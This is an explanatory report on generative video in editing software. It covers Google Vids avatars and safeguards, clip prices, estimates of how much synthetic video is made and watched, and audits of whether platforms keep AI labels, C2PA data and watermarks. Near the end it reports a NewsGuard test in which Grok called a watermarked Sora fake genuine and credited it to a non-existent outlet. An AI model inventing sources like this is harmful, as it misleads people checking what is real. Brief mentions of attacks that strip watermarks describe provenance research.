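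To add a ready-made presenter, the user opens a scene in Vids, clicks "Avatar" and types the script. The user then picks a face, listens to its voice and clicks "Generate". The presenter appears in the scene a few minutes later. In April 2026, Google limited each generation to 30 seconds, or about 75 words at an ordinary speaking pace. Vids has 53 ready-made avatars, some photorealistic and some in cartoon or graphic-novel styles. They can speak 29 languages. Directions in square brackets, such as "[excitedly]", change the delivery.

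The biggest practical advantage is that when a rule or a price changes, the company can edit the script and generate the scene again without finding the same employee, shirt and meeting room.

Users can also design a custom presenter with a text prompt or a form. They can choose from more than 30 voices, put a company logo on the presenter's clothes, and upload pictures of a product for the presenter to hold or an office for it to stand in. Li's *AI avatars in Google Vids are now available for free users* reported that free accounts have had access to custom avatars since June, at first only in the United States.

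A personal avatar looks and sounds like the user. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google Vids now lets you create a personal avatar at no cost* that the feature became free in Vids on 17 November. The user scans a QR code and records their face and voice on a phone. For the same process in the Gemini app, Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* rules out sunglasses, masks, hats, and other voices or faces in the background. The account owner must make the recording and be at least 18.

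On 3 November, *Creating your own avatar in Google Vids just got a lot easier* (Mehta, 2026) described a new option that builds a custom avatar from an uploaded picture. A photograph is a weaker check on identity than a live recording, because a user could upload a colleague's staff portrait unless Google compares the picture with the account holder. McNeal reports that Google postponed a release of custom avatars to personal accounts at the beginning of November, a day after announcing it, and did not explain why. It is unclear whether the photo option was part of that release.

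### Safeguards and administrators

Google applies stricter safeguards to personal avatars than to ordinary clips. The table is based on Google's help pages for Vids and the July 2026 announcements, including *Create, edit and star in videos with two Google Vids updates* (Luk, 2026).

| Safeguard in Google Vids | Generated clips | Synthetic presenters |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Not stated | Not stated |
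| Invisible watermark | SynthID in every generated clip | SynthID in Omni clips with personal avatars |
| C2PA data | Not stated | Not stated |
| Limits on real people | General policy on prohibited uses | Ready-made avatars are not real people; personal avatars show only the account holder |
| Administrator's control | Can turn off Vids, or in some plans only its AI features | Can also turn off personal avatars |
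| Minimum age | Not stated | 18 for personal avatars |

Administrators can choose between settings that stop generation, but each has a drawback. The broadest option is to turn off Vids entirely. According to Google's *Turn Vids on or off for users*, they can do this for one department or group, but if the whole organisation turns Vids off, nobody there can open Vids files shared by other companies.

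A narrower switch turns off Gemini features but leaves the editor working. In July 2026, Google listed it as available on certain Enterprise and education plans, but not on the Business plans that smaller companies buy. The switch also appears to cover Docs, Sheets and Slides as well as Vids, so a school might have to give up writing help in Docs to stop pupils from generating video. Schools on the Education Fundamentals and Education Standard plans don't have this problem because their plans don't include AI clips.

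Personal avatars have their own switch, which is on by default and covers the organisation's whole domain. A bank, for example, could turn avatars off if it wanted generated shots in its adverts but no synthetic copies of its managers. At launch, personal avatars were not available in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK (Google, *Cast yourself in AI video clips using your personal avatar*, 2026).

Canva blocks inappropriate prompts and moderates content. Microsoft lets administrators control access to Clipchamp, and only users in organisations that have enabled it see the option to create a video with Copilot. Copilot doesn't generate pictures in Clipchamp, so it can't put a real person's face into an invented scene, but the synthetic voice can still read a false script.

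### A staff training video

Suppose a garden centre wants a two-minute video on forklift safety. The manager has a Business Standard account and 50 seconds of phone footage of the yard. A ready-made presenter speaks for another 50 seconds. Because nobody would want to stage an accident, the manager generates two ten-second shots, one of a load slipping off the forks and one of a forklift reversing towards a pedestrian.

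The presenter uses two of the account's 25 monthly avatar generations, and the accident shots use 20 of its 500 seconds of clips if the first attempts are good enough. Even a free account could be enough, since it allows six avatar generations and 60 seconds of clips a month.

The manager should check the accident shots before thinking about labels. Google warns that generated videos "may not represent real-world situations". The model might leave out the driver's seat belt or show a load too high for the truck, and a trainee who copied the mistake could hurt somebody. By comparison, an AI-generated presenter probably does a trainee little harm.

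The manager then downloads the video as an MP4. The phone footage has no watermark, but the accident shots contain SynthID, and the presenter's scenes should too, because Google promises the watermark in "every generated clip". The video has no visible AI label unless the manager adds a caption. Google's announcements do not mention C2PA data for Vids, so the file may not contain any.

Emailing the MP4 or sharing it through Google Drive does not change these marks. The watermark may still survive if an employee forwards the video through a chat app that compresses it. Google lets users download a video as an animated GIF, which has no sound and so loses any watermark in the presenter's voice.

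A new employee who wonders whether the accidents really happened can upload the video to Gemini. Google says the app scans the picture and sound and reports which segments contain the watermark. The check takes files of up to 90 seconds and 100 MB, according to PPC Land's *Google Vids gains Gemini Omni editing and avatars for paid users only*, so the employee would first have to cut the video in two. The results could still locate the generated shots better than the Content Credentials in the fishing documentary, but they would not show who wrote the prompts or approved the script.

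The garden centre may not have that information either, because in April Vids kept the history of prompts and generated clips only until the user closed the browser tab. A Premiere project stores both. Separately saved prompts would help the manager if an accident led to a dispute over the training.

Every viewer would see a caption such as "AI-generated presenter and accident scenes", and the law requires some businesses to disclose such material. A caption matters more if the manager appears as a personal avatar, because staff will assume that their boss said those words on camera. As on YouTube, deleting an avatar does not delete the finished videos made with it, so a company could still be showing new staff a welcome from a manager who left years earlier.

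## How much synthetic video is being made and seen

CapCut, Canva, Google Vids and YouTube have brought video generators to a huge number of people, but their user counts don't show how much footage those people produce. Existing figures for videos made, uploaded, recommended and watched are easy to confuse, and they can differ enormously without contradicting each other. A user may generate ten clips and upload only one, which a platform may recommend to nobody or to millions.

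### The price of a 15-second clip

In April 2026, Higgsfield charged $0.30 per second for Seedance 2.0 video with sound, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. A 15-second clip therefore cost $4.50. In September, TMTPost published much lower Chinese prices, which the table converts at 7 yuan to the dollar.

| Model and market | Price per second | One 15-second clip | Four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
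| Seedance 2.0, Higgsfield, April | $0.30 | $4.50 | $18.00 |
| Seedance 2.0 Fast, Higgsfield, April | $0.24 | $3.60 | $14.40 |
| Seedance 2.0, China, September | 0.44 yuan | $0.94 | $3.77 |
| Seedance 2.5 at 480p, China, September | 0.60 yuan | $1.29 | $5.14 |
| Seedance 2.5 at 720p, China, September | 1.36 yuan | $2.91 | $11.66 |
| MiniMax H3, China, September | about 0.10 yuan | $0.21 | $0.86 |

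The average cost of a usable clip is the price of one attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. No good published figure exists for that share, so the four attempts are only an illustration.

Higgsfield and the Chinese reseller serve different markets, so a price cut doesn't explain the whole gap between $4.50 and $0.94. But TMTPost does report discounts of up to 45% on Seedance 2.0 after MiniMax released H3, a cheaper rival, at the end of July. One director said he used to settle for disappointing Seedance clips because another attempt cost too much, and that he could now practise on H3. Lower prices can lead people to make more clips without publishing more.

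MiniMax also lets people run H3 on their own hardware, where each additional clip costs almost nothing. One drama company spent 150,000 yuan (about $21,000) on such a setup but kept buying Seedance because a single polished video could take nearly two hours.

The price of generating video in editing programs depends on the subscription. A 15-second Seedance 2.0 clip uses 2,700 of the 4,000 monthly credits in Adobe's Creative Cloud Pro plan, while Google gives every Vids user 60 free seconds a month. Providers still pay for the hardware used to make free clips, which helps explain why free services have quotas. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimate this cost at $0.30 to $1.20 for an eight-second 720p clip.

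Whole productions make a better comparison than stock clips or short shoots, whose costs depend heavily on the licence and the crew. TMTPost puts the cost of a live-action Chinese short drama at 400,000 to 500,000 yuan and an ordinary AI one at 50,000 to 80,000, including wages. The founder of one AI studio limits spending on models to a third of the budget. At the September price of Seedance 2.0, that share would buy roughly 10 to 17 hours of footage, so the studio can discard many takes and still spend far less than it would on actors and locations.

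### What platforms recommend

Some of the most quoted figures come from Kapwing, a company that sells a video editor. For its *AI Slop Report*, Kapwing opened a new YouTube account in October 2025 and went through the first 500 Shorts. It judged 104 (21%) to be AI-generated and 165 (33%) to be "brainrot", meaning compulsive, nonsensical video that often involves AI. Kapwing does not state how far the two groups overlap, so the two figures can't be added together.

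YouTube chooses each Short based partly on data about the account, including its watch history. A sample of 500 videos shown to one account is therefore much weaker evidence than 500 videos drawn at random, and a second account might have produced a very different result.

Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* repeated the test on TikTok in May 2026 and classed 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as slop. A heading in the report mistakenly gives the share as one in three. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) applies the result to new users in general, although it describes one account.

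Kapwing says TikTok's share is nearly three times YouTube's, but the tests were seven months apart and used different definitions. The TikTok test counted any video with obvious AI visuals, regardless of quality. It also counted low-quality compilations with AI scripts and voiceovers, which may contain no generated pictures.

Kapwing also checked 10,742 videos on TikTok's pages for popular tags. Slop made up 57.4% of children's videos, 35.0% of science and education videos, 33.8% of health videos and 1.3% of fashion videos. On the #cartoonkids page, people had made only three of the 100 videos. These pages show what TikTok features under a tag, which may differ from what a particular child sees.

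AI Forensics, a research group that doesn't sell a video editor, reached a figure close to Kapwing's for YouTube. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) summarises the group's June 2025 audit, in which it searched Instagram and TikTok for common hashtags unrelated to AI. About 25% of the top results contained AI-generated material. AI Forensics examined search results and Kapwing examined a feed, so neither figure exactly confirms the other, but together they suggest that AI-generated material already made up a substantial minority of what these platforms promoted in 2025.

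### What people watch

The best evidence on viewing covers only misinformation. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), fact-checkers examined posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain about the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. The researchers weighted their sample by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be included as one with 10,000.

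Misinformation made up about 25% of the TikTok sample and 12% of the YouTube sample. AI-generated posts accounted for 24% of that misinformation on TikTok and 19% on YouTube. Multiplying these figures suggests that AI-generated misinformation was about 6% of what people watched on these subjects on TikTok and about 2% on YouTube. The study did not count accurate or harmless AI videos, so the total share of AI video would be higher.

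The shares were much lower on platforms that carry more than video. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* gives 7% for Facebook, 4.4% for X and 2.6% for Instagram. These figures include posts with AI-generated images as well as those with AI-generated video.

In a 2025 study, Kapwing checked the top 100 YouTube channels in each country, about 15,000 in all, and classed 278 as AI slop, according to the Daily Dot. Those channels had more than 63 billion views and an estimated $117 million in annual revenue. The largest, India's Bandar Apna Dost, posts videos of a realistic monkey in human situations and may earn about $4.25 million a year. The revenue figures assume an average payment per thousand views, so actual earnings could be quite different.

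YouTube reports an average of 200 billion Shorts views a day, so the 278 channels' lifetime total of 63 billion views equals less than eight hours of Shorts viewing. The count excludes smaller channels and AI videos on channels that also post recorded footage, so the true total must be higher. Still, a few channels can earn a great deal from AI video that makes up only a small part of what people watch on YouTube.

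Making more video does not necessarily lead people to watch more of it. TMTPost describes Chinese drama companies that used AI to produce more shows, but viewers' time and advertisers' budgets did not grow to match. Only about 2% of domestic short dramas become hits. Payment for some AI dramas shown abroad has fallen to a dollar or less per 10,000 views, and companies that expanded in the spring were laying off staff by September.

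### What people upload

TikTok has published the clearest count of labelled uploads, reporting more than 1.3 billion videos in November 2025 (TikTok, 2025). ChannelX (2026) gave a total of more than 3 billion in July 2026. C2PA describes the newer total as "pieces of content", so it may include still pictures.

TikTok added about 1.7 billion labels in eight months, or roughly 7 million a day. That is more than it added in all its earlier years of labelling. Some of the growth may come from better labelling, since TikTok was testing an invisible watermark in November, and some of the labels may be on older posts.

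Coignion and colleagues cite a near-complete census that estimated 269 million new TikTok posts on one day in April 2024. Seven million AI uploads would be about 2.6% of that. The real share is probably higher, because many AI posts carry no label, but it would have to be about ten times as high to match the 25% that AI Forensics found in search results.

Kapwing suggests that "sheer saturation" may explain its 59% figure, and cites the 1.3 billion labelled videos. At the 2024 rate, however, people upload that many posts in about five days. Unless TikTok fails to label the great majority of AI videos, they probably make up a far higher share of its new-account feed than of its uploads. This may be because popular AI videos attract more viewers, or because accounts that mass-produce video are better at getting it recommended.

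Meta and YouTube are harder to assess. Under EU law, platforms report their moderation decisions to a public database, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 9.31% of Instagram's decisions between January 2025 and September 2026 concerned synthetic media. Nearly all of those were removals or demotions, so the figure does not show how many posts Instagram labelled. YouTube does not appear to use the database's synthetic media tag. Its figure of a million channels a day using AI tools does not count uploads.

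### What people generate

Coignion and colleagues estimate that specialised text-to-video services will make 6.2 to 9.5 billion videos in 2026. The lower figure combines their measurements of two services with numbers six companies have disclosed.

| Service | Evidence | Videos per year |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine (xAI) | Company count for 30 days, divided by four | 3.8 billion |
| Veo in Google's Flow | Company count for five months of 2025 | 660 million |
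| Higgsfield | Company count for early 2026, with an estimated video share | 560 million |
| MiniMax | Company total to the end of 2025 | 430 million |
| Kling | Company rate at the end of 2025 | 360 million |
| Vidu | Company total to October 2025 | 267 million |
| HeyGen | Public counter, monitored for about 90 days | 111 million |
| Sora | Public feed, recorded for 54 days | 22 million |

Grok Imagine supplies about 60% of this total. It makes about four variations for each prompt, and the researchers count each set as one video. Counting every variation would raise Grok's figure to about 15 billion. Some videos may also be counted twice, because Higgsfield and HeyGen sell access to other companies' models.

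The central estimate of 7.16 billion is almost the same as the number of videos uploaded to YouTube in a year, about 7.3 billion. But the generated clips average 6.5 seconds, assuming other services' clips are about as long as Sora's, while YouTube videos average more than ten minutes. Measured in seconds of footage, the generators' output is about 1% of YouTube's uploads and 2% of TikTok's. Many generated clips never leave the user's account, so the share that reaches either site must be smaller.

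### Whether editing programs raised the volume

Coignion and colleagues deliberately exclude generators built into broader creative programs, such as Adobe's and Canva's. ByteDance publishes no count for Seedance. The upper end of Coignion and colleagues' range includes guesses of about 1 billion videos a year for ByteDance, across CapCut, Jimeng and the chatbot Doubao, and 700 million for several Google services, including Shorts remixes. Neither number is based on measurement, so even this careful estimate cannot show how many videos editing programs added.

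The timing shows that AI video did not need generative tools in editing software to become common. AI Forensics found its 25% in June 2025, before Veo 3 reached Shorts. TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos four months before Seedance 2.0 appeared in CapCut, and eight months before Premiere could generate a shot from a prompt. The faster growth since then is consistent with editing software having increased the volume, but it could equally come from Grok Imagine, lower prices or better labelling.

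Putting a generator inside a familiar app probably leads people to make more synthetic video, because they don't have to find another service, pay for it and move files. Ready-made effects make it especially easy to produce many similar videos. Tang and Wikström found hundreds of TikTok videos of animals doing the same "motorbike dance", all made from one AI template, and some accounts posted dozens of such videos a day. There also seems to be real demand. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube shares data on how creators are using AI*, reports that nearly two-thirds of people who post videos want to use AI to insert themselves into them. However, YouTube commissioned that study while promoting a tool that does this, and many people who like the idea will never make a video.

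Some video generated in editing software replaces video that would otherwise have been generated elsewhere. The AI studio founder who spoke to TMTPost makes clips in a separate service called LibTV, then edits vertical dramas in Jianying and horizontal ones in DaVinci Resolve. If the studio switched to a generator in one of its editing programs, that program's count of generated clips would rise, but the total across all services would stay the same.

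Free tools on phones have probably led many people to make clips they would not otherwise have made. The effect on professionals is likely to be smaller, because they already had access to the same models. How much this adds to the total amount of synthetic video is unknown.

YouTube already has the data to test whether its built-in tool increased the volume of AI video or mostly replaced outside generators. It introduced Gemini Omni remixes in May 2026, but not in the EU or the UK. If the tool increased the volume, the share of AI videos among new Shorts should have risen faster in the United States than in the UK after that date. If it mostly replaced outside generators, the trends in both countries should have stayed about the same. Other differences between the countries could affect the result, but the comparison would be far better evidence than a worldwide total.

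### Telling one tool's output from another's

Provenance data could distinguish many of the tools. Rijsbosch and colleagues generated files with ten popular services in September 2026. Files from CapCut and Adobe had readable C2PA data, which can name the software. Kling's files had simpler metadata and a visible watermark, and Luma's had only a visible watermark.

TikTok also puts a distinct visible label on CapCut's AI output, so it could presumably count those videos separately, but its published total combines all tools and labelling methods. Outside researchers have less data because platforms strip most provenance data from the copies people can download. They could still sample public TikTok posts and count the CapCut labels, which would give a minimum figure for one editing program on one platform.

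Productions made with more than one tool would complicate any such count. When the AI studio finishes a drama in Jianying, the exported file may identify only Jianying, even though the pictures came from LibTV.

Output from open models is the hardest to measure, because a researcher cannot tell unmarked files made by these models from files that lost their marks during upload. Subtracting the marked videos from an estimate of all AI videos would therefore not show how many came from open models.

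### Harm and harmless use

The same lack of data makes it difficult to attribute particular harms to editing software. The fake fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt is one of the few prominent cases in which the tool, Seedance 2.0, has been identified. Adding that model to an editor changed little about what it could do. The OECD's *AI-Generated Harmful Content Spreads Widely on TikTok* (2025) reports 4.5 billion views in one month for posts from hundreds of accounts, but it names no generator, so it is not evidence against CapCut or any other editor.

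Many people also make AI video for good reasons. *Examining AI-generated historical narratives and their reception* (2026) describes projects that depict overlooked women in science or make Holocaust survivors look younger for educational campaigns aimed at young people. Creators of first-person history scenes on TikTok say they want to make viewers curious and encourage them to do their own research. German memorial sites have objected to mass-produced videos that trivialise the Holocaust and have asked platforms to act against them. Both positions are reasonable, because a vivid reconstruction can interest a teenager in history even if it is inaccurate.

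Kapwing's report includes a similar case, Jonathan Laramy's *Chloe VS History*, which has a realistic AI presenter. Laramy criticises careless competitors, but viewers have criticised his own videos for inaccuracies. Under Kapwing's TikTok definition, obvious AI visuals would be enough to make a video slop, so its 59% figure doesn't measure how much video is harmful or worthless.

Studies of social media feeds also miss much of the ordinary use of generative video. A forklift safety video made in Google Vids may be seen only by a company's staff, and a researcher scrolling through Shorts would probably not notice two generated seconds in a documentary. Feed studies mostly find video made to attract strangers' attention, which is probably also where slop is most common.

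## Tests of whether labels survive export and upload

Most generated clips have a readable mark when they leave the program that made them. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested ten tools and found machine-readable data about AI origin in 15 of the 17 files they generated. Problems usually start when someone opens the file in other software or uploads it to a social platform. Even a mark that survives may appear only as a line in a description that few viewers open.

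### Two audits from October 2025

Washington Post reporters generated one video with Sora for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) and confirmed that its Content Credentials named Sora and included the phrase "Created using Generative AI". They posted it with the default settings on eight platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, X and LinkedIn. All eight removed the credentials, and seven gave viewers no sign that the video was synthetic. YouTube called it "Altered or synthetic content", but only in the description, and did not mention AI.

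Eight identical results suggest that removing the data was part of normal processing, even at Google, Meta and LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, which all sat on C2PA's steering committee. A test with a single video can't show how often a platform misses AI content. A Google spokesperson told The Washington Post that adoption would take time.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger test and published the results on 23 October. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest was the best at labelling images, but labelled only 55%. TikTok labelled only AI videos made with its own tool.

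Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators. Incompatible standards can't fully explain those failures, because a company that runs both the generator and the platform can choose a mark it knows how to read.

### The tests repeated in 2026

Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved since October.

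In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues asked each of their ten tools for a photorealistic person walking down a street. They uploaded the results from an empty account and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 files, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. The table gives the results for the eight videos. The study marks some labels with a separate symbol, apparently to show that they appeared only in the post's description.

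| Video made with | Marks in the file | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | C2PA | Description only | Yes | No | Description only |
| CapCut | C2PA, visible watermark | Description only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini | C2PA, SynthID, visible watermark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grok | C2PA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's Sora 2 | C2PA | Yes | No | Yes | No |
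| HappyHorse | Other metadata, visible watermark | Description only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kling | Other metadata, visible watermark | No | Yes | No | No |
| Luma | Visible watermark only | No | No | No | Yes |

Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% partly reflects the different mix of tools, but the platform also seems to have improved. In September it labelled all five files from Meta, Google and OpenAI, the three companies in the March audit. That would be unlikely if it still missed six out of seven. TikTok labelled three of the same five.

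IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, reports that YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI in March. In September, YouTube failed to label an OpenAI video with valid Content Credentials but labelled the Luma video, which had no machine-readable mark. The detector YouTube introduced in May probably identified the Luma video, so YouTube may now be better at recognising some generated footage than at consistently reading Content Credentials.

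The first two rows matter most for editing software. The Adobe video had valid credentials when it reached all four platforms, but only TikTok showed a label that viewers would see while scrolling. CapCut's video did slightly better. Both videos were single generated clips. None of these audits uploaded an edited film that mixed recorded and generated shots, so they don't show what would happen to a film like the fishing-town documentary.

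### Where the marks go missing

A mark can disappear before anyone uploads the file. OpenAI lists format changes, resizing and screenshots among the things that remove or break metadata. Screen recording does the same, because it creates a new file from the pixels on the display. Exporting from an editor without C2PA support also loses the credentials. People do these things for ordinary reasons, such as shrinking a file to email it.

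The platform then compresses each upload again, usually into several versions for different screens and connection speeds, so the original manifest no longer matches the file. A platform can sign a new one, as TikTok does. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts and found that TikTok had consistently added C2PA data about its own AI labels. Some of the YouTube downloads also contained C2PA data.

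Platforms can still label files they compress if they read the original data first. In March, however, several platforms were reading the wrong part of the file. IPTC's standard Digital Source Type field records how a picture was made. Meta's generator wrote it in ordinary photo metadata. OpenAI and Google put it inside a C2PA manifest but followed different versions of the specification.

Instagram seemed to check the ordinary metadata but not C2PA, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest checked both but still missed Google's files, because it could read only the simpler form that OpenAI used. A viewer could therefore see a label on one company's AI-generated file and none on another's, even though both companies had marked their files as AI-generated. IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both places. Instagram may have since started checking C2PA, because in September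 it labelled an OpenAI video whose only detectable mark was C2PA data.

Indicator also found that the result depended partly on the device it uploaded from, possibly because a phone app processes a video before sending it.

Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that platforms sometimes use C2PA data "for internal purposes" without displaying it. An outside tester can't distinguish this from a failure to read the file, but the remedy is different because a platform that already reads the data only needs to decide to show it.

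Labels can also be present but not easy to see. In the sample of 10,722 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected in late August, 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. The rest were in the description, one or two clicks away. TikTok and X showed all of theirs directly. According to Indicator, Google announced a disclosure in July 2026 for adverts made or changed with AI, but put it behind a three-dot menu.

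### What happens to real posts

Upload tests use fresh files with their marks intact. People who want to pass off a fake as real may use unmarked tools or remove the marks, so platforms probably label a smaller share of their posts than of the test files.

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested this by searching the four platforms for words such as "war", "police" and "storm", and for terms about AI. Three researchers checked 500 of the posts for deepfakes, defined broadly as realistic generated or manipulated content that could pass as genuine. They found 43 deepfakes among the posts from searches that did not mention AI, and only 14 of them (33%) had a platform label. The rate varied from 20% to 50% between platforms, but each of those percentages is based on a handful of posts.

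The deepfakes in the whole sample, including those from searches about AI, had a median of 160,000 views. They included invented war footage and many depictions of politicians. Some were short segments inside longer compilations. Editing software makes such compilations easy to produce, and a single label describes them poorly.

The true labelling rate could be lower still, because the researchers counted a post as AI only when they saw clear signs. They would have missed the most convincing fakes, which are also less likely to have an obvious mark. But the study can't show how many of the 29 unlabelled deepfakes ever had a mark for the platform to read. Some may have come from open models that add none.

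Visible watermarks did little to make up for missing labels. Of 141 posts made with AI or other 3D rendering, 31 had a watermark or text about AI in the picture, and in 14 of those it was only a small Gemini symbol in the corner. Most of the 31 also had a platform label or a caption that mentioned AI.

Even so, labelling has probably improved since 2025. In its June 2025 audit, AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found labels on only 23% of the AI posts among Instagram's top search results, but that was about three posts out of 13, so the comparison is weak. The 2026 sample gives better evidence, because the share of posts with labels rises steadily with upload date. YouTube's share jumps for videos uploaded from July onwards, soon after it introduced its detector. A growing supply of AI video could explain part of the steady rise, but probably not all of YouTube's jump.

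### Real footage with an AI label

Platforms can also make the opposite error and put an AI label on a real recording. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on real pictures after minor retouching. Meta had been applying the label when a post's metadata indicated the use of an AI tool. It changed the wording to "AI info" that July.

The "AI info" label is fairer to a photographer who has removed a speck of dust, but less useful to someone watching a wholly generated video, because it covers both. TikTok's approach seems better. It labels a post as containing AI-generated media, and a user who taps the label on a phone may learn whether the post is "AI-modified" or "AI-generated". Neither label shows which part of the picture or which seconds of the video came from AI.

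Complaints have continued since Meta's change. *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI*, Vít's article on a Czech technology site, describes people who only took a photograph and still got a "Made with AI" or "AI info" label. AI Directory, summarising an article in The Verge, reports that Meta and YouTube have labelled human-made posts as AI.

None of the upload audits included untouched recordings as a control, so they measure missing labels but not false ones. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 500 posts, which allow a rough estimate of false labels. They did not classify 323 of the posts as generated or manipulated, but five of those 323 had an AI label. If all five were real, the rate of false labels would be about 1.5%. The researchers suspect that the labels were right and they had missed the signs. In this sample, at least, platforms failed to label generated or manipulated posts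 far more often than they labelled real posts as AI.

False labels could become more common if platforms rely more on detectors, depending on which ones they choose. In spring 2026, NewsGuard (2026) tested five commercial detectors on 15 authentic photographs related to the war between the United States and Iran. ScamAI labeled six (40%) as AI-generated, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes. The test used photographs rather than videos, and social platforms may use better systems.

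The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports that most of the detectors it tested missed small AI edits to real images, including one in a picture the White House had posted of an arrested woman. The detectors performed well on real videos, such as iPhone recordings and news clips.

If a lightly edited recording keeps its Content Credentials through export and upload, a platform may give it the same label as a complete fake. If the credentials are lost, a detector may find nothing, even when the edit has changed what the picture means. An editor who uses Generative Extend to hold a shot for another second could get either result, depending largely on the export format and the platform.

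### How well invisible watermarks survive

Invisible watermarks are meant to survive the loss of metadata. Researchers usually score them by bit accuracy, the share of hidden bits that a decoder reads correctly. An unmarked picture should score about 50%, because the decoder is effectively guessing. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) counts a watermark as present above 75%. If a mark had 100 bits and each guess were like a coin toss, fewer than one in a million unmarked pictures would pass that threshold. A watermark check can therefore have a much lower rate of accidental false alarms than the weaker detectors in NewsGuard's test.

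Ordinary uploading seems to do watermarks little harm. In the September test, most of the C2PA data was gone after the platforms processed the files, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect their own watermarks. Only four of the 17 files had a SynthID watermark to begin with, and only one of those was a video, so the result is encouraging but too limited to establish a survival rate.

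Generating new footage from a marked picture is a harder test and a common use of editing software. When an editor gives Premiere or CapCut a watermarked still as a reference frame, the model draws every frame of the video anew. *WaTeRFlow* (2025) presents a watermark designed for this case and tests it with two kinds of video generator. The watermark had higher bit accuracy than the competing methods in every frame evaluated, and it also withstood H.264 compression afterwards. The watermark's developers ran these tests, and the results do not show that SynthID or Adobe's marks would survive the same process.

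AI editing can damage watermarks even when the user isn't trying to hide anything. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) argues that developers should stress-test any hidden signal against such editing and tell users when a mark is likely to fail. These steps would be especially useful in programs such as Premiere, which let people generate a clip with one model and alter it with another.

Deliberate attacks are much more successful. Young and colleagues cite attacks, including the winning entry in a 2024 competition, that removed nearly all watermarks with little loss of quality. A single survival figure would therefore mislead, because a watermark that survives almost all ordinary uploads could still be removed by nearly any skilled attacker.

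*Authenticated Contradictions* examines a form of forgery in which an image has a valid C2PA manifest that doesn't mention AI and a watermark that indicates AI. Software would accept such an image as authentic if it read only the manifest, and call it synthetic if it read only the watermark. The study proposes checking both and treating a disagreement as a warning. This seems sensible, and it would take a platform little extra work if it already ran both checks.

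### Whether several marks work better than one

The companies behind these systems accept that each mark can fail, so they combine them. OpenAI, which adds both C2PA data and SynthID to its images, says the two systems "reinforce each other" because metadata carries more detail and a watermark can survive when the metadata is lost. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* reports that the company considers the combination more resilient than either layer alone. Young and colleagues at Microsoft also recommend linking a secure manifest to an invisible watermark.

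Suppose, for illustration, that uploading removes metadata 90% of the time and a watermark 10% of the time, and that the two losses are independent. A video carrying both would lose both in 9% of uploads, while a video carrying only a watermark would lose it in 10%. Adding metadata would therefore make the labeling only slightly more durable. It would be useful mainly for the detail it provides when it survives, or when the watermark leads a checker to a stored copy.

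The September upload test offers some support for combining marks. Regrouping its results by the marks in each file gives these rates:

| Marks the testers could detect | Files | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA data and SynthID | 4 | 11 of 13 (85%) |
| C2PA data without SynthID | 7 | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| Neither | 6 | 8 of 21 (38%) |

The pattern fits the companies' claim, but the test wasn't designed to check it. Two of the four files with both marks came from Google's Gemini, and one of the labels they received was on YouTube, which Google owns. CapCut's files may also have had a watermark that outsiders can't read. The platforms might instead have been better at recognising metadata from large American companies. A fair test, which none of the audits ran, would upload the same video in four versions: with both marks, with each one alone, and with neither.

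The downloaded files are more convincing evidence, because the watermark remained readable after the platforms had stripped the metadata from them. So adding a watermark does help against ordinary processing, but much less against someone determined to hide a video's origin. In their comparison of methods, Young and colleagues credit the combination of C2PA data and a watermark with resisting removal by platforms, but not by attackers.

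Adding a detector as another layer may help less than it appears to. The benchmark *RobustSora* (2025) measures whether detectors of AI video rely partly on watermark patterns instead of recognising generated footage. A detector that did would probably fail on the same files as the watermark check, so a platform would be wrong to treat its result as independent confirmation.

A surviving mark is also useless to a viewer who has no way to read it. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detection tools from thirteen AI companies, including Adobe, Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. Seven appeared to have none. Of the other six, only one had a tool that recognised every test image from its own generator. OpenAI said its checker covered images at first and added audio on 31 July, but it did not mention video.

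Some people will ask a chatbot whether a video is real. The Decoder describes a NewsGuard test in which chatbots examined fake Sora videos that still had their visible watermarks. Gemini recognised all of them, ChatGPT missed 7.5% and Grok missed 30%. In one case, Grok treated the Sora watermark as evidence that the footage was genuine and attributed the footage to "Sora News", a news organisation that doesn't exist.

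## Experiments on whether viewers recognise AI video and heed labels

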